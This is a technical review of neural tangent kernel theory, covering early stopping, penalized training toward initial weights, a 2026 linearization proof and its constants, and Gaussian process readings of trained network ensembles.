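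Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, choose when to stop without a validation set, but they need to know or estimate the noise variance σ². The basic rule is to stop once the mean squared training error has fallen to σ², since any further decrease would come from fitting noise. In a sample of size N, however, the mean squared noise differs from σ² by order σ²/√N. This limits the basic rule to an error rate of about N^(−1/2), even when a faster rate is possible.

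To fix this, they smooth the residuals, giving more weight to directions with large eigenvalues, and compare the result with the noise level expected after smoothing. They repeat this for several degrees of smoothing and stop only when the residuals pass the comparison at every degree. They also choose the width by increasing it until the estimated approximation error is small enough. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, the procedure achieves the optimal rate even when b and the smoothness of f* are unknown. Their experiments used Gaussian kernel models, not trained networks.

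### When fitting the noise does harm

Lai and colleagues studied wide ReLU networks trained without early stopping on equally spaced one-dimensional inputs. After a time T of order N² log N, the network's output is almost exactly a set of straight lines between neighboring data points. The error then stays above a positive constant however large N is. Averaging the squared noise along these lines gives about ⅔σ².

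On the sphere, the evidence is weaker than Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 suggest. Lai and colleagues object that the claim of a constant error after long training rests on an earlier, unproved statement. Yicheng Li and colleagues proved that, with inputs uniform on the sphere, the error of the fully trained network falls more slowly than any power of N. Interpolation is therefore much worse than stopping early, but its error could still go to zero as N grows.

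Interpolation can be harmless when the input dimension grows along with N. Inputs are then nearly orthogonal, so the kernel matrix contains something close to a multiple of the identity, which acts as a built-in ridge term. In a fixed dimension, harmless interpolation requires an unusually shaped kernel. Haas and colleagues constructed one in 2023 by adding a very narrow spike to a smooth kernel. The solution follows a smooth curve except in a tiny neighborhood of each training input, where it jumps to the noisy target.

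Such a spiky solution has a small average error but is fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) measured the error when an adversary can shift each test input slightly. The adversary can move an input onto a nearby spike, and they proved that the spiky solution's error becomes infinite after a finite training time. Kernel models of deep ReLU networks achieve the optimal rate under the same attack if training is stopped early.

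These results seem to conflict with reports of networks that fit noisy labels and still predict well. Lai and colleagues suggest that many of those networks had not fully fitted the noise. Experimenters often stop training when the network classifies every training example correctly, which can happen long before the training loss reaches zero. In their tests on synthetic data and CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on clean labels reached this point close to the best stopping time. With more corrupted labels, networks reached it later relative to the best stopping time and had lost more accuracy by then.

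## The proof for penalized training, 2025 to 2026

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues gave the proof that Hu and colleagues had left out in a 2025 preprint, which appeared in the AISTATS proceedings in May 2026. They showed that, under the distance penalty, a wide network stays close to its linearized model throughout training. The network therefore ends near the ridge solution, and the error goes to zero as the width grows.

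### What the theorems state

The theorems cover fully connected networks of any depth in the NTK parametrization, with one output and n units in every hidden layer. As in 2019, the activation φ and its derivative must be Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU. The N training points stay fixed as n grows, and every update uses all of them. The penalty is ½β‖θ − θ₀‖².

Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 concern gradient flow. Let L be the penalized loss, R₀ a bound on the starting error ‖g₀‖, K a bound on the norm of the Jacobian on the training set, and θ̃ₜ the weights of the linearized model trained separately on the same loss. For β > 0 and a large enough width, the following holds at all times t, with probability arbitrarily close to 1:

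‖∇L(θₜ)‖ ≤ KR₀ exp(−ηβt/2),

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ < 2KR₀/β,

‖θₜ − θ̃ₜ‖ ≤ C₁ (log n)ᶜ/√n,

|f(x, θₜ) − f_lin(x, θ̃ₜ)| ≤ C₂ (log n)ᶜ/√n for every x of length at most 1.

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the data, the architecture and β, but not on n or t. Theorems G.1 and G.2 give the same bounds for gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, except that the decay is geometric instead of exponential.

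In the unpenalized theory, the smallest kernel eigenvalue λ_min sets the speed of convergence and must be positive. In the penalized theory, β sets the speed and must be positive instead. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues list distinct inputs and a positive λ_min among their general assumptions, but their proof for β > 0 uses neither. It therefore also covers repeated inputs with different targets, which the 2019 theorem had to exclude.

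### Why the gradient decays

The old proof tracked the training error, which no longer goes to zero. In the earlier example with targets 1.0 and 0.6 and β = 0.1, the linearized model's outputs end at 0.86 and 0.66, so the norm of the training error falls from 1.17 to 0.15 and stays there. The gradient of the penalized loss, however, does go to zero.

To show that the same happens in the network, the proof looks at the Hessian of the penalized loss:

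∇²L(θ) = Σᵢ gᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ, θ) + J(θ)ᵀJ(θ) + βI,

where gᵢ is the training error at point i. Only the sum over the training points can have negative eigenvalues, and this is where width helps. The network's own second derivatives are of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the training error never exceeds its starting value, so the norm of the sum is at most KR₀(log n)ᶜ/√n. The matrix JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues, and βI adds β to all of them. Once the network is wide enough that

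KR₀(log n)ᶜ/√n ≤ β/2,

every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least β/2.

Under gradient flow the gradient itself changes at the rate −η∇²L(θₜ)∇L(θₜ). Its squared norm therefore satisfies

d‖∇L(θₜ)‖²/dt ≤ −ηβ‖∇L(θₜ)‖²,

which gives the exponential decay. The penalty has zero gradient at θ₀, so the initial gradient is just J(θ₀)ᵀg₀, with norm at most KR₀. The weights move at speed η‖∇L(θₜ)‖, and integrating this over all time gives the distance 2KR₀/β.

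As in the 2019 proof, the estimates hold only inside a ball around θ₀, and a continuity argument shows that the weights never leave it. The constant K in the Jacobian bound does not depend on the ball's radius, so one can fix K, then set the radius to 2KR₀/β, then choose a width for which the bound holds throughout that ball.

The same calculation shows that training finds the global minimum of the penalized loss. In a wide enough network, this loss is strongly convex throughout any fixed ball around θ₀, even though a network's loss is not convex in general. Every global minimum lies within R₀/√β of θ₀, since the penalty alone would otherwise exceed the starting loss. A ball that contains both this region and the training path therefore contains only one point with zero gradient, which is the global minimum, and the weights converge to it.

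Without a penalty, the Hessian argument has to change. The p × p matrix JᵀJ has rank at most N, so at least p − N of its eigenvalues are zero, and nothing offsets the small negative eigenvalues of the sum. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues point out that the unpenalized gradient Jᵀg lies in the row space of J, where the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are those of the kernel matrix. The gradient therefore decays at a rate of at least ηλ_min/3, so the theorems can include β = 0, with c₀ = λ_min/3 in place of β/2.

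### From the path of the weights to the gap

It remains to compare the network with the linearized model. The proof splits the difference in their outputs into two parts:

f(x, θₜ) − f_lin(x, θₜ) and f_lin(x, θₜ) − f_lin(x, θ̃ₜ).

The first part is the error of the Taylor expansion at the network's current weights. It grows no faster than the change in the Jacobian times the speed of the weights. Let C = 2KR₀/β be the radius from before, and let K′ bound the gradient of the output at a single input, so that K = √N K′. Then the first part is at most K′C²(log n)ᶜ/√n.

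The second part compares one linear model at two weight vectors, so it is at most K′ times the distance between them. Let δₜ = θₜ − θ̃ₜ and J₀ = J(θ₀). Subtracting the two equations of motion gives

dδₜ/dt = −η(J₀ᵀJ₀ + βI)δₜ − ηΔₜ,

where Δₜ is the error that linearization makes in the gradient at θₜ. Its norm is at most (KCR₀ + K²C²)(log n)ᶜ/√n. The matrix in front of δₜ shrinks every direction at a rate of at least ηβ, so an error made at time u has faded by the factor exp(−ηβ(t − u)) by time t. Adding up all past errors gives

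‖δₜ‖ ≤ (1/β)(KCR₀ + K²C²)(log n)ᶜ/√n.

This fading is the pull between the two paths that was missing from the argument for auxiliary variables.

Equation 105 of the preprint mistakenly has J₀J₀ᵀ in place of J₀ᵀJ₀. J₀J₀ᵀ is the N × N kernel matrix, which cannot multiply a vector of p weights. The error affects the constant, because the kernel matrix can have a positive smallest eigenvalue while J₀ᵀJ₀ has many zero eigenvalues when p > N. The preprint therefore divides by c₀ + β when it should divide by β. With c₀ = 1 and β = 0.01, the corrected bound on ‖δₜ‖ is about 100 times as large. The theorem still holds for every β > 0, since it only requires that some constant exists.

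The mistake is more serious when β = 0, because the corrected equation then does not shrink δₜ at all in directions outside the row space of J₀. A constant bound on Δₜ is not enough in this case, since the errors could accumulate indefinitely. The proof can be fixed by using the decay of the training error. The component of Δₜ that can leave the row space is (J(θₜ) − J₀)ᵀgₜ, and without a penalty gₜ decays exponentially, so the total contribution of this component is finite and of order (log n)ᶜ/√n. We know gₜ decays because the gradient does, and ‖Jᵀg‖ is at least √λ times ‖g‖, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the current kernel matrix. The unpenalized theorem therefore still holds, but its proof again depends on the training error going to zero.

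### A shorter argument for a positive penalty

For β > 0, the bound on the gap does not need the gradient to decay. The earlier bound from the penalized loss already keeps the weights within ρ = R₀/√β of their starting values. By Taylor's theorem, the linearization error at the training points is then at most ½Kρ²(log n)ᶜ/√n at any time, however long the weights keep moving inside the ball. The equation for δₜ needs only a constant bound on Δₜ, because the penalty makes old errors fade. The result is

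‖δₜ‖ ≤ (1/β)(KρR₀ + ½K²ρ²)(log n)ᶜ/√n.

The decay of the gradient is still useful because it shows that the weights converge and how fast. But the shorter argument's bound on how far the weights travel, ρ, is smaller than the proof's bound, 2KR₀/β, unless β exceeds 4K². In the example with two training points, K is at least √2, so the proof's bound is at least 33. The shorter argument gives 3.7, and the weights of the linearized model move 0.9.

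### How wide the network has to be

The theorem says that the gap vanishes as the width grows, but its constants are large. The proof gives

C₂ = K′C² + (K′/β)(KCR₀ + K²C²), with C = 2KR₀/β.

If the output gradients and the starting errors are all of size about 1, then K′ = 1 and both K and R₀ are about √N. The constant becomes

C₂ = 6(N/β)² + 4(N/β)³.

With N = 100 and β = 0.5, this is about 32 million. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the bound on the gap falls to 1 at a width n of about 10¹⁵, where √n is about 32 million. A gap of 1 is as large as the starting errors, and lowering the bound to 0.1 would require 100 times as many units.

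Most of this width comes from loose estimates. Under the same assumptions, the shorter argument gives a constant of

½(N/β) + (N/β)^(3/2) + ½(N/β)²,

which is about 23,000 in this case and corresponds to a width of about 500 million. The table compares the two, again for a gap of 1. The value β = 79 is the ridge term that gave the best error rate for 10,000 points in ten dimensions.

| Training points N | Penalty β | Width from the paper's constants | Width from the shorter argument |
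|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 50 | 3,100 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10,000 | 79 | 7 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10⁷ |

These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so an actual network may track its linearized model at a far smaller width. The figures only illustrate how the bound scales, because they set every unknown constant to 1 and omit the Jacobian bound's own width requirement, for which the lemma gives no number. Different steps of the proof also need very different widths. The condition that makes the gradient decay requires only n ≥ 4(N/β)², or 160,000 units in the first row.

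Both constants depend on N and β only through the ratio N/β. If β stays fixed while N grows, as in the Gaussian process choice β = σ², the required width grows as N⁶ in the paper's bound and as N⁴ in the shorter one. The required width does not grow with N if β grows in proportion to N. β scales this way when the loss averages the squared errors and the penalty coefficient stays fixed. But this scaling biases the ridge solution. The kernel's eigenvalues add up to about N when its diagonal entries are 1, so with β = N/2 the ridge solution corrects at most two thirds of the error in any direction, however much data there is.

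Penalties between these extremes require intermediate widths. The penalty with the best error rate grows as N^((d−1)/(2d−1)) for inputs on the sphere in d dimensions. For d = 10, the paper's bound then requires a width of order N^3.2. That width is for a fixed gap, but the gap would have to shrink as N grows for the network to match the ridge solution's error rate. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues do not address this, since their theorems keep N fixed.

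Every term of C₂ is proportional to R₀², so observation noise affects the bound in the same way as it did in 2019.

### The learning rate

For gradient descent, Theorem G.1 requires a learning rate of at most

β/(8(λ_max + β)²),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the analytic kernel matrix. The linearized model converges for any rate below about 2/(λ_max + β) in a wide network. Dividing one limit by the other gives 16(λ_max + β)/β, so the proof allows only a small fraction of the rates that work for the linearized model.

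With λ_max = 10 and β = 0.5, the linearized model converges at learning rates up to 0.19, but the theorem only covers rates up to 0.00057, about 336 times smaller. At that rate, the gradient is guaranteed to shrink by at least 0.014% per step, which halves it within about 4,900 steps. The linearized model, trained at half its own limit, needs about 14 steps to halve the error in its slowest direction. The gap widens with more data because λ_max grows in proportion to N. For fixed β, the theorem's limit therefore falls as 1/N², while the linearized model's limit falls only as 1/N.

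This restriction comes from the way the proof treats a single step. One step changes the gradient according to

∇L(θₜ₊₁) = (I − ηH)∇L(θₜ),

where H is the average Hessian along the step. The proof expands the square of the right side and bounds the term with H and the term with H² separately, using the smallest eigenvalue for one and twice the largest for the other. Taking them together is more efficient. In a wide network, the eigenvalues of H lie between about β and about λ_max + β, so the step shrinks the gradient whenever η is below 2/(λ_max + β) and the width is large enough for that η. The theorem should therefore hold for essentially the same learning rates as the linearized model. Above that limit the linearized model itself generally diverges.

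The proof for gradient descent is less complete than the one for gradient flow. It assumes that the training error never exceeds its starting value, which the paper proves only for gradient flow. This is easy to fix, because the error anywhere in the ball is at most R₀ + KC, and a somewhat larger width absorbs the difference. For Theorem G.2, the paper works out the Taylor error but leaves the comparison of the two weight vectors to the reader as analogous. The comparison works because each step multiplies the previous difference between the vectors by a factor below 1 and adds an error of order (log n)ᶜ/√n.

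### Earlier proofs with a penalty

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues say they are the first to show formally that, in the limit of infinite width, the distance penalty amounts to observation noise in the Gaussian process. They also say in their introduction that earlier papers using this penalty all assumed the linear regime without proof. That is true of Hu and colleagues' paper, but not of Nitanda and Suzuki's *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020).

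Nitanda and Suzuki studied a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and trained the biases and both layers' weights. The units start in pairs with equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so the initial output is zero. Each step uses a new example and updates the weights to reduce the squared error on that example plus a distance penalty. The final predictor uses the weights averaged over all T steps.

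Their Proposition A compares this network with a kernel model that receives the same examples in the same order. For any number of steps T and any accuracy ε, there is a width at which the two differ by at most ε, at every step up to T and at every input in the support of the data. The result also holds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent without averaging. They therefore proved linearization under the distance penalty in 2020, for a limited number of steps.

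The proof had to avoid assuming a positive λ_min because the kernel's eigenvalues approach zero as the number of examples grows, so guarantees that depend on the smallest one become weak when there is enough data to learn well. It also had to show that the trained network stays close to its linearized kernel model at all inputs simultaneously, as the later proofs for early stopping did.

The proof controls the network one step at a time. If the output is bounded at one step, then every unit's weights move by at most order 1/√n in the next, which bounds the new output. If d(t) is the bound after t steps, the argument gives

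d(t + 1) = 112(t + 1)(d(t) + 1), with d(0) = 0.

The bound is about 25,000 after two steps, and covering a third step requires about 92 billion hidden units. Nitanda and Suzuki describe the required width as exponential in T and say that reducing it was not their aim. The recursion actually grows faster than an exponential because of the factor t + 1.

In the part of their proof that compares the network with the kernel model, each step can multiply the existing gap by up to 1 + 12η, and they ignore the small reduction that the penalty would provide. The network stays near the kernel model because training is short relative to the width. For a network of fixed width, the bound becomes useless as T grows, whereas the bound of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues is the same at all times.

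The end point also differs. With a new example at every step, the kernel model approaches the minimizer of the expected penalized loss rather than the ridge solution for a fixed set of N targets. But the estimates in Proposition A hold for any sequence of examples with bounded inputs and targets, including examples drawn repeatedly from a fixed training set. One could therefore first choose T large enough for the averaged kernel model to come close to the ridge solution, and then choose a width large enough for the network to stay close to the kernel model up to T. With the limits taken in that order, most of what is needed to prove convergence to kernel ridge regression was available in 2020.

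Nitanda and Suzuki used Proposition A to derive an error rate for noisy targets. If f* lies in the kernel's function space, the expected squared error is of order T^(−1/(1+b)), where b again describes how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay and T is also the number of examples. This is the same optimal rate as for networks with early stopping, and smoother targets give faster rates. The 2026 theorems include no comparable result.

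In a 2021 paper, Tianyang Hu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network trained with weight decay is near the ridge solution within a limited window of training steps. The 2026 paper does not discuss this proof. The table compares the three results.

| | Nitanda and Suzuki | Tianyang Hu and colleagues | Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, smooth | One hidden layer, ReLU, output weights fixed | Any depth, smooth |
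| Penalty | Distance from θ₀ | Weight decay | Distance from θ₀ |
| Updates | One example at a time | Full training set | Full training set |
| Times covered | Up to a chosen T | A window of steps | All |
| Training points | Grow with T | Grow with the width | Fixed |
| Error rate for f* | Optimal | Optimal | None |

The claim to be first therefore holds in a narrower form. Neither earlier proof shows that a network of fixed width stays near the ridge solution when training continues indefinitely, and neither covers more than one hidden layer. For weight decay, such a result may not be true, as the example with two orthogonal inputs suggested. The 2026 proof fails for weight decay at its first step, because the penalty is already large at θ₀, so the starting loss no longer limits how far the weights can move.

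The third paper, *A Non-Parametric Regression Viewpoint* (Suh, Ko and Huo, 2022), studies deep ReLU networks trained on noisy targets, with f* in the function space of the network's kernel. Its theorems state that, without early stopping, the error of plain gradient descent stays above zero, while gradient descent with a squared penalty on the weights reaches the optimal rate. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues say that this work uses the distance penalty and assumes the linear regime.

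Even an optimal error rate would not prove that the trained network converges to its linearized kernel model. If the network and the ridge solution are both within some distance of f*, they are within twice that distance of each other on average over inputs. They therefore agree as the number of training points grows, but for a fixed dataset the gap between them need not shrink with width. The 2026 theorems prove that this gap vanishes as width grows, but only for smooth activations, so they do not apply to the ReLU networks that Suh and colleagues studied.

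## Starting function, weight scaling and the Gaussian process reading, 2020 to 2026

The 2026 theorems show that a wide network with a distance penalty ends near a ridge solution that still contains the network's random starting function. A single network gives kernel ridge regression with zero prior mean only if this function is removed. Interpreting a set of trained networks as a Gaussian process posterior also requires knowing what the differences between them measure.

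### What remains of the starting function

Let A = Θ(x′, X)(Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹ be the row of weights that kernel ridge regression gives to the N targets when it predicts at x′. In the infinite-width limit, training ends at

Ay + [f(x′, θ₀) − A f(X, θ₀)].

The first term is ridge regression with zero prior mean, and the bracket depends only on the random start. At infinite width, f(·, θ₀) is a draw from a zero-mean Gaussian process. Its covariance κ, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, equals the part of Θ that comes from training the output layer. In a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases, κ(x, x) is 1/(L + 1) of Θ(x, x), or half when there is one hidden layer.

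Hu and colleagues treat the starting output as another kind of noise, because it does not depend on the labels. Training from a nonzero start is then equivalent to kernel regression with correlated Gaussian noise on the training and test labels.

Without a penalty, the network fits its targets exactly, so the bracket is zero at the training inputs. A penalty that keeps the network from fitting noise in the targets also keeps it from fully removing its random starting function. A fraction β/(s + β) of that function remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. In the earlier example with two similar inputs and β = 0.1, this fraction is 5% in the direction where the outputs move together and 50% in the direction where they move apart.

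### Subtracting, pairing and averaging

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues remove the starting function by training a shifted network,

f̃(x, θ) = f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) + m(x),

where m is any prior mean the user chooses. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, in the infinite-width limit, training ends at m(x′) + A(y − m(X)).

The proof is short. The two added terms do not depend on θ, so f̃ has the same Jacobian as f. Its training error f̃(X, θ) − y equals f(X, θ) − ỹ, with shifted targets ỹ = y + f(X, θ₀) − m(X). Training f̃ on y therefore changes the weights in exactly the same way as training f on ỹ. By the linearization theorem, f ends at

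f(x′, θ₀) + A(ỹ − f(X, θ₀)) = f(x′, θ₀) + A(y − m(X)).

Subtracting f(x′, θ₀) and adding m(x′) gives the result. The remaining randomness comes from the empirical kernel and vanishes only in the infinite-width limit.

The method must store θ₀, which doubles the memory for weights, and it needs an extra forward pass through the starting network. It needs no gradients through f(x, θ₀) or m, so it takes less compute than training two networks.

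The shift should also help the network stay near its linearized model, because the bounds on the gap between the two grow with the square of the starting error. A random starting function adds the trace of κ(X, X) to the squared starting error on average. The shift removes this term and leaves a starting error of m(X) − y, which a prior mean close to the targets reduces further.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested an informative prior mean on two synthetic tasks with noisy targets:

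f₁(x) = sin x + 0.5 sin 5x + 0.2 sin 20x,

f₂(x) = sin x + 0.3 cos 7x − 0.2 sin 15x.

They trained a two-layer network on the first task and used the result as the prior mean for the second. This gave lower test error on the second task than training from scratch with zero prior mean, most clearly with 20 or fewer training points. The two tasks are well suited to this approach because they share their largest component. If the first network had learned f₁ perfectly, the mean square of the function left to learn, averaged over a full period, would fall from about 0.57 to 0.21. The experiment shows that a prior mean can be useful, but it does not test linearization.

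Hu and colleagues had already used a different method in 2019, which combines two copies of a network g:

f(x, θ) = (g(x, θ₁) − g(x, θ₂))/√2.

Both copies start from the same random weights, so the output starts at exactly zero. Each copy contributes half of the kernel, so f has the same kernel as g. Using two copies doubles the number of weights to train.

Pairing the copies also cancels the leading error of the linearization, although the convergence theorems do not use this. In the linearized model, the two copies move equally far in opposite directions, so the quadratic terms of their Taylor expansions are equal and cancel when one copy's output is subtracted from the other's.

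An older trick duplicates only the units of the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite outgoing weights. Hu and colleagues point out that this changes the kernel in deep networks. The initial output is zero whatever the last hidden layer receives, so all weights below the last two layers start with zero gradient. A network with one hidden layer has no such weights, so the paired units of Nitanda and Suzuki do not cause this problem.

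To see whether the starting output matters in practice, Hu and colleagues reused their task with the digits 5 and 8, this time training both layers of the network. They mixed the two copies in different proportions, which changed the size of the starting output but not the kernel. Test error fell as the starting output shrank.

One can also average many networks with independent random starts. The starting functions have mean zero, so the average approaches Ay, but slowly. With five networks, the random part still has 45% of a single network's standard deviation. On Kin8nm, a standard regression dataset, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.099 for one network with zero prior mean and 0.104 for an ensemble of five. A wide network without a penalty had an error of 0.788, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting function.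 A Gaussian process with a conventional Matérn kernel, approximated with 200 inducing points, had the lowest error, 0.075.

### Why zero output weights give a different kernel

A simpler idea is to set the weights and bias of the output layer to zero at the start. The output is then zero everywhere, with no second copy to store. But the gradient for every earlier weight contains the output weights as a factor, so these gradients are zero too. Only the output layer contributes to the kernel, which becomes

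Θ̂(x′, x) = (1/n) xᴸ(x′)ᵀxᴸ(x) + 1,

where xᴸ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and the 1 comes from the output bias. As Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show, this converges to the NNGP kernel and not to Θ.

The network still performs kernel ridge regression with zero prior mean, but with a different kernel. Changing β cannot compensate, because the kernels differ in shape as well as size. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the NNGP kernel between two orthogonal inputs of equal length is 32% of its value between either input and itself, compared with 16% for the tangent kernel.

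### Penalties and learning rates in the standard parametrization

The results so far assume the NTK parametrization, whereas most software uses the standard one. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues convert between the two by a change of variables. A weight in a layer with nₗ inputs is 1/√nₗ times as large in the standard parametrization, while biases stay the same. To follow the same training path, a network in the standard parametrization needs two adjustments:

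- The penalty multiplies the squared change in each weight by nₗ. The factor for biases is 1.
- The learning rate for each weight is η/nₗ. For biases it is η.

The factors cancel in the pull toward the start, so the penalty acts at the same rate ηβ on every weight.

If the penalty is left unweighted, the ridge solution changes. Let Θ_first be the first layer's part of the kernel in the NTK parametrization, Θ_bias the biases' part, Θ_rest the remainder, and d the input dimension. The linearized model then performs ridge regression with the kernel

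Θ_rest + (d/n)Θ_first + (1/n)Θ_bias

and the ridge term β/n. As the width n grows, the influence of the first layer and the biases vanishes along with the regularization.

The proof by Lee and colleagues uses the same learning rate, η/n, for all weights, which has a similar effect when there is no penalty. This rate again multiplies the first layer's contribution to the kernel by d/n and the biases' contribution by 1/n. With d = 10 inputs and n = 10,000 hidden units, these factors are 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, so the first layer and the biases have hardly moved by the time the other weights have fitted the data.

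Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues make this argument for β = 0. With a correctly weighted penalty, the learning rates affect only the speed of training, because the linearized loss has a single minimum. The first layer and the biases would eventually reach their proper values even at the common rate, but in this example the biases would learn 10,000 times more slowly than they should. Within any fixed training time, they remain untrained as the width grows.

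### The mean matches the posterior, but the spread does not

Over random starts, the trained output averages to Ay, the posterior mean for kernel Θ, zero prior mean and noise variance β. Since the output is a linear function of Gaussian starting values, its covariance follows directly:

κ(x′, x′) + Aκ(X, X)Aᵀ − Aκ(X, x′) − κ(x′, X)Aᵀ.

The posterior covariance is

Θ(x′, x′) − AΘ(X, x′).

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues note that the first formula mixes two kernels and is generally not the posterior covariance of any Gaussian process. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise states that when networks are trained without a penalty, their distribution "permits no Bayesian posterior interpretation".

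The mismatch has two causes. The starting functions have covariance κ, whereas the prior has covariance Θ, and every network is trained on the same noisy targets, so the spread across networks does not include the uncertainty caused by noise. Replacing κ with Θ in the first formula fixes only the first problem and leaves the covariance too small by βAAᵀ. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* reports a similar result for other losses. When κ = Θ, the approximate ensemble covariance is always smaller than the covariance from the Laplace approximation, a standard Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

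The size of the mismatch depends on the location. One example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases, one training point, β = 0.1 and inputs scaled so that Θ(x, x) = 1.

| | Variance at the training input | Variance at an orthogonal input |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with a distance penalty | 0.004 | 0.464 |
| The same, each with its own noise added to the target | 0.087 | 0.467 |
| Posterior with the NNGP kernel | 0.083 | 0.458 |
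| Posterior with the tangent kernel | 0.091 | 0.977 |

Most of the missing variance at the training input comes from noise in the target, while almost all of it at the orthogonal input comes from the starting function, which has half the prior's variance.

The dependence on starting weights is easier to see in a linear model. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights each, trained on 20 points. Away from the data, the ensembles' variance was proportional to the square of the starting weights' scale. It matched the true Bayesian variance only when that scale equaled the prior's.

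### Changing the ensemble to recover the posterior

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proposed a fix for both problems. They add to each network a fixed random function

δ(x) = J(x, θ₀)θ*,

where θ* is an independent draw of starting weights with the output layer set to zero. At infinite width, δ is independent of f(·, θ₀) and has covariance Θ − κ. The sum of the two therefore starts as a draw from the prior with covariance Θ, and the Jacobian does not change because δ is never trained.

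For noisy data, each network is also trained on its own copy of the targets, with fresh noise of variance σ² added, and with a distance penalty with β = σ². The fresh noise supplies the missing βAAᵀ, so each trained network is a sample from the posterior. The penalty divides each weight's squared change by that weight's starting variance. This agrees with the layerwise rule above when the weights have variance one in the NTK parametrization.

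The 2026 theorems justify the linearization He and colleagues assumed, at least for smooth activations, because adding δ and fresh noise changes only the targets that f is trained to fit.

He et al. proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the new ensemble is never more confident than one with noisy targets and a penalty but no δ. They also tested networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on 20 training points in two clusters. Only the ensemble with δ had variances that matched the exact posterior, while the others were overconfident away from the data.

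The benefit in image classification varied. He and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mix of digits and unfamiliar letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the new ensembles had an error rate more than 15% lower than the alternatives. On digits alone, their error was about 0.2% higher. When the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 and used street-number photographs as the unfamiliar images, the ensembles showed no clear difference in errors at a given confidence.

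An appendix to *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* describes a variant that replaces each network with its linearized model. This variant gives exact posterior samples for the empirical kernel at any width, because the penalized problem becomes strongly convex and its solution does not depend on where training starts.

### Estimating the covariance directly

An ensemble estimates the covariance from random samples. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, compute it from a small set of additional networks instead. Let uᵢ and sᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Θ(X, X). The amount by which the data reduce the prior variance can be written as

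AΘ(X, x′) = Σᵢ sᵢ(Auᵢ)² + σ²AAᵀ.

The number Auᵢ is the ridge prediction at x′ when the targets are the entries of uᵢ. A network with its starting output subtracted can learn this prediction by gradient descent on the penalized loss. The method trains one such network for each of the largest eigenvalues, which come from a partial singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. Further networks trained on pure noise can estimate the last term.

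An estimate that leaves out the noise term or the small eigenvalues subtracts too little, so it is an upper bound on the variance. In a one-dimensional test, an estimate with five predictors and no noise term looked similar to the exact posterior. The bound can still be loose near the data. In the example with one training point, dropping the noise term raises the variance estimate at that point from 0.091 to 0.174 but barely changes it at the orthogonal input.

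In *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) use a single network to estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble of the kind He and colleagues proposed, for noiseless targets. For a known test point x′, they train the network to predict the kernel values Θ(X, x′) between the training points and x′. Without a penalty and with a starting output near zero, its prediction at x′ converges to Θ(x′, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x′). Subtracting this from Θ(x′, x′) gives the variance. A distance penalty would extend the method to noisy targets, because the prediction would then converge to AΘ(X, x′).

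Zanger and colleagues make the test point a second input to the network, so they don't have to train a new network for every test point. This is an approximation, because the network has to generalize to test points it has not seen. The method was competitive with ensembles, and sometimes better, in tests on detecting unfamiliar images and exploring a video game.

Bayesian inference on the output layer alone corresponds to the NNGP kernel and understates uncertainty. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) modifies the last layer's kernel to approximate the tangent kernel, with about the same amount of computation. *AdaptNTK* (2026) uses the empirical tangent kernel of a trained finite network as the covariance. This linearizes the network around its learned weights, so it does not require the weights to have stayed near their initial values.

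At finite width, the choice of weights used to compute the kernel can matter a great deal. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) tested a Gaussian process with the tangent kernel at random initialization on a particle physics problem. The Gaussian process underestimated the peak of the target function, and its uncertainty was far too small even though it accounted for errors in the data. The paper concludes that this kernel does not faithfully represent the trained network. The infinite-width formulas may therefore describe an actual network's uncertainty poorly.

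### Noise in the updates

All of these methods use β to represent errors in the targets. Random noise in the weight updates leads to a different Gaussian process. *Learning curves for deep neural networks* (Cohen, Malka and Ringel, 2019) reviews training with weight decay, a vanishing learning rate and Gaussian noise added to every update. The weights keep fluctuating, but their distribution approaches a stationary one that does not depend on where they started. With squared error and infinite width, the outputs follow a Gaussian process posterior with the NNGP kernel.

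In this case, the spread of the outputs is a true posterior covariance, but the noise variance in the formula reflects the strength of the noise in the updates. It equals the variance of the errors in the targets only if the user sets it to match.

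## Measured gaps at finite width, 2019 to 2026

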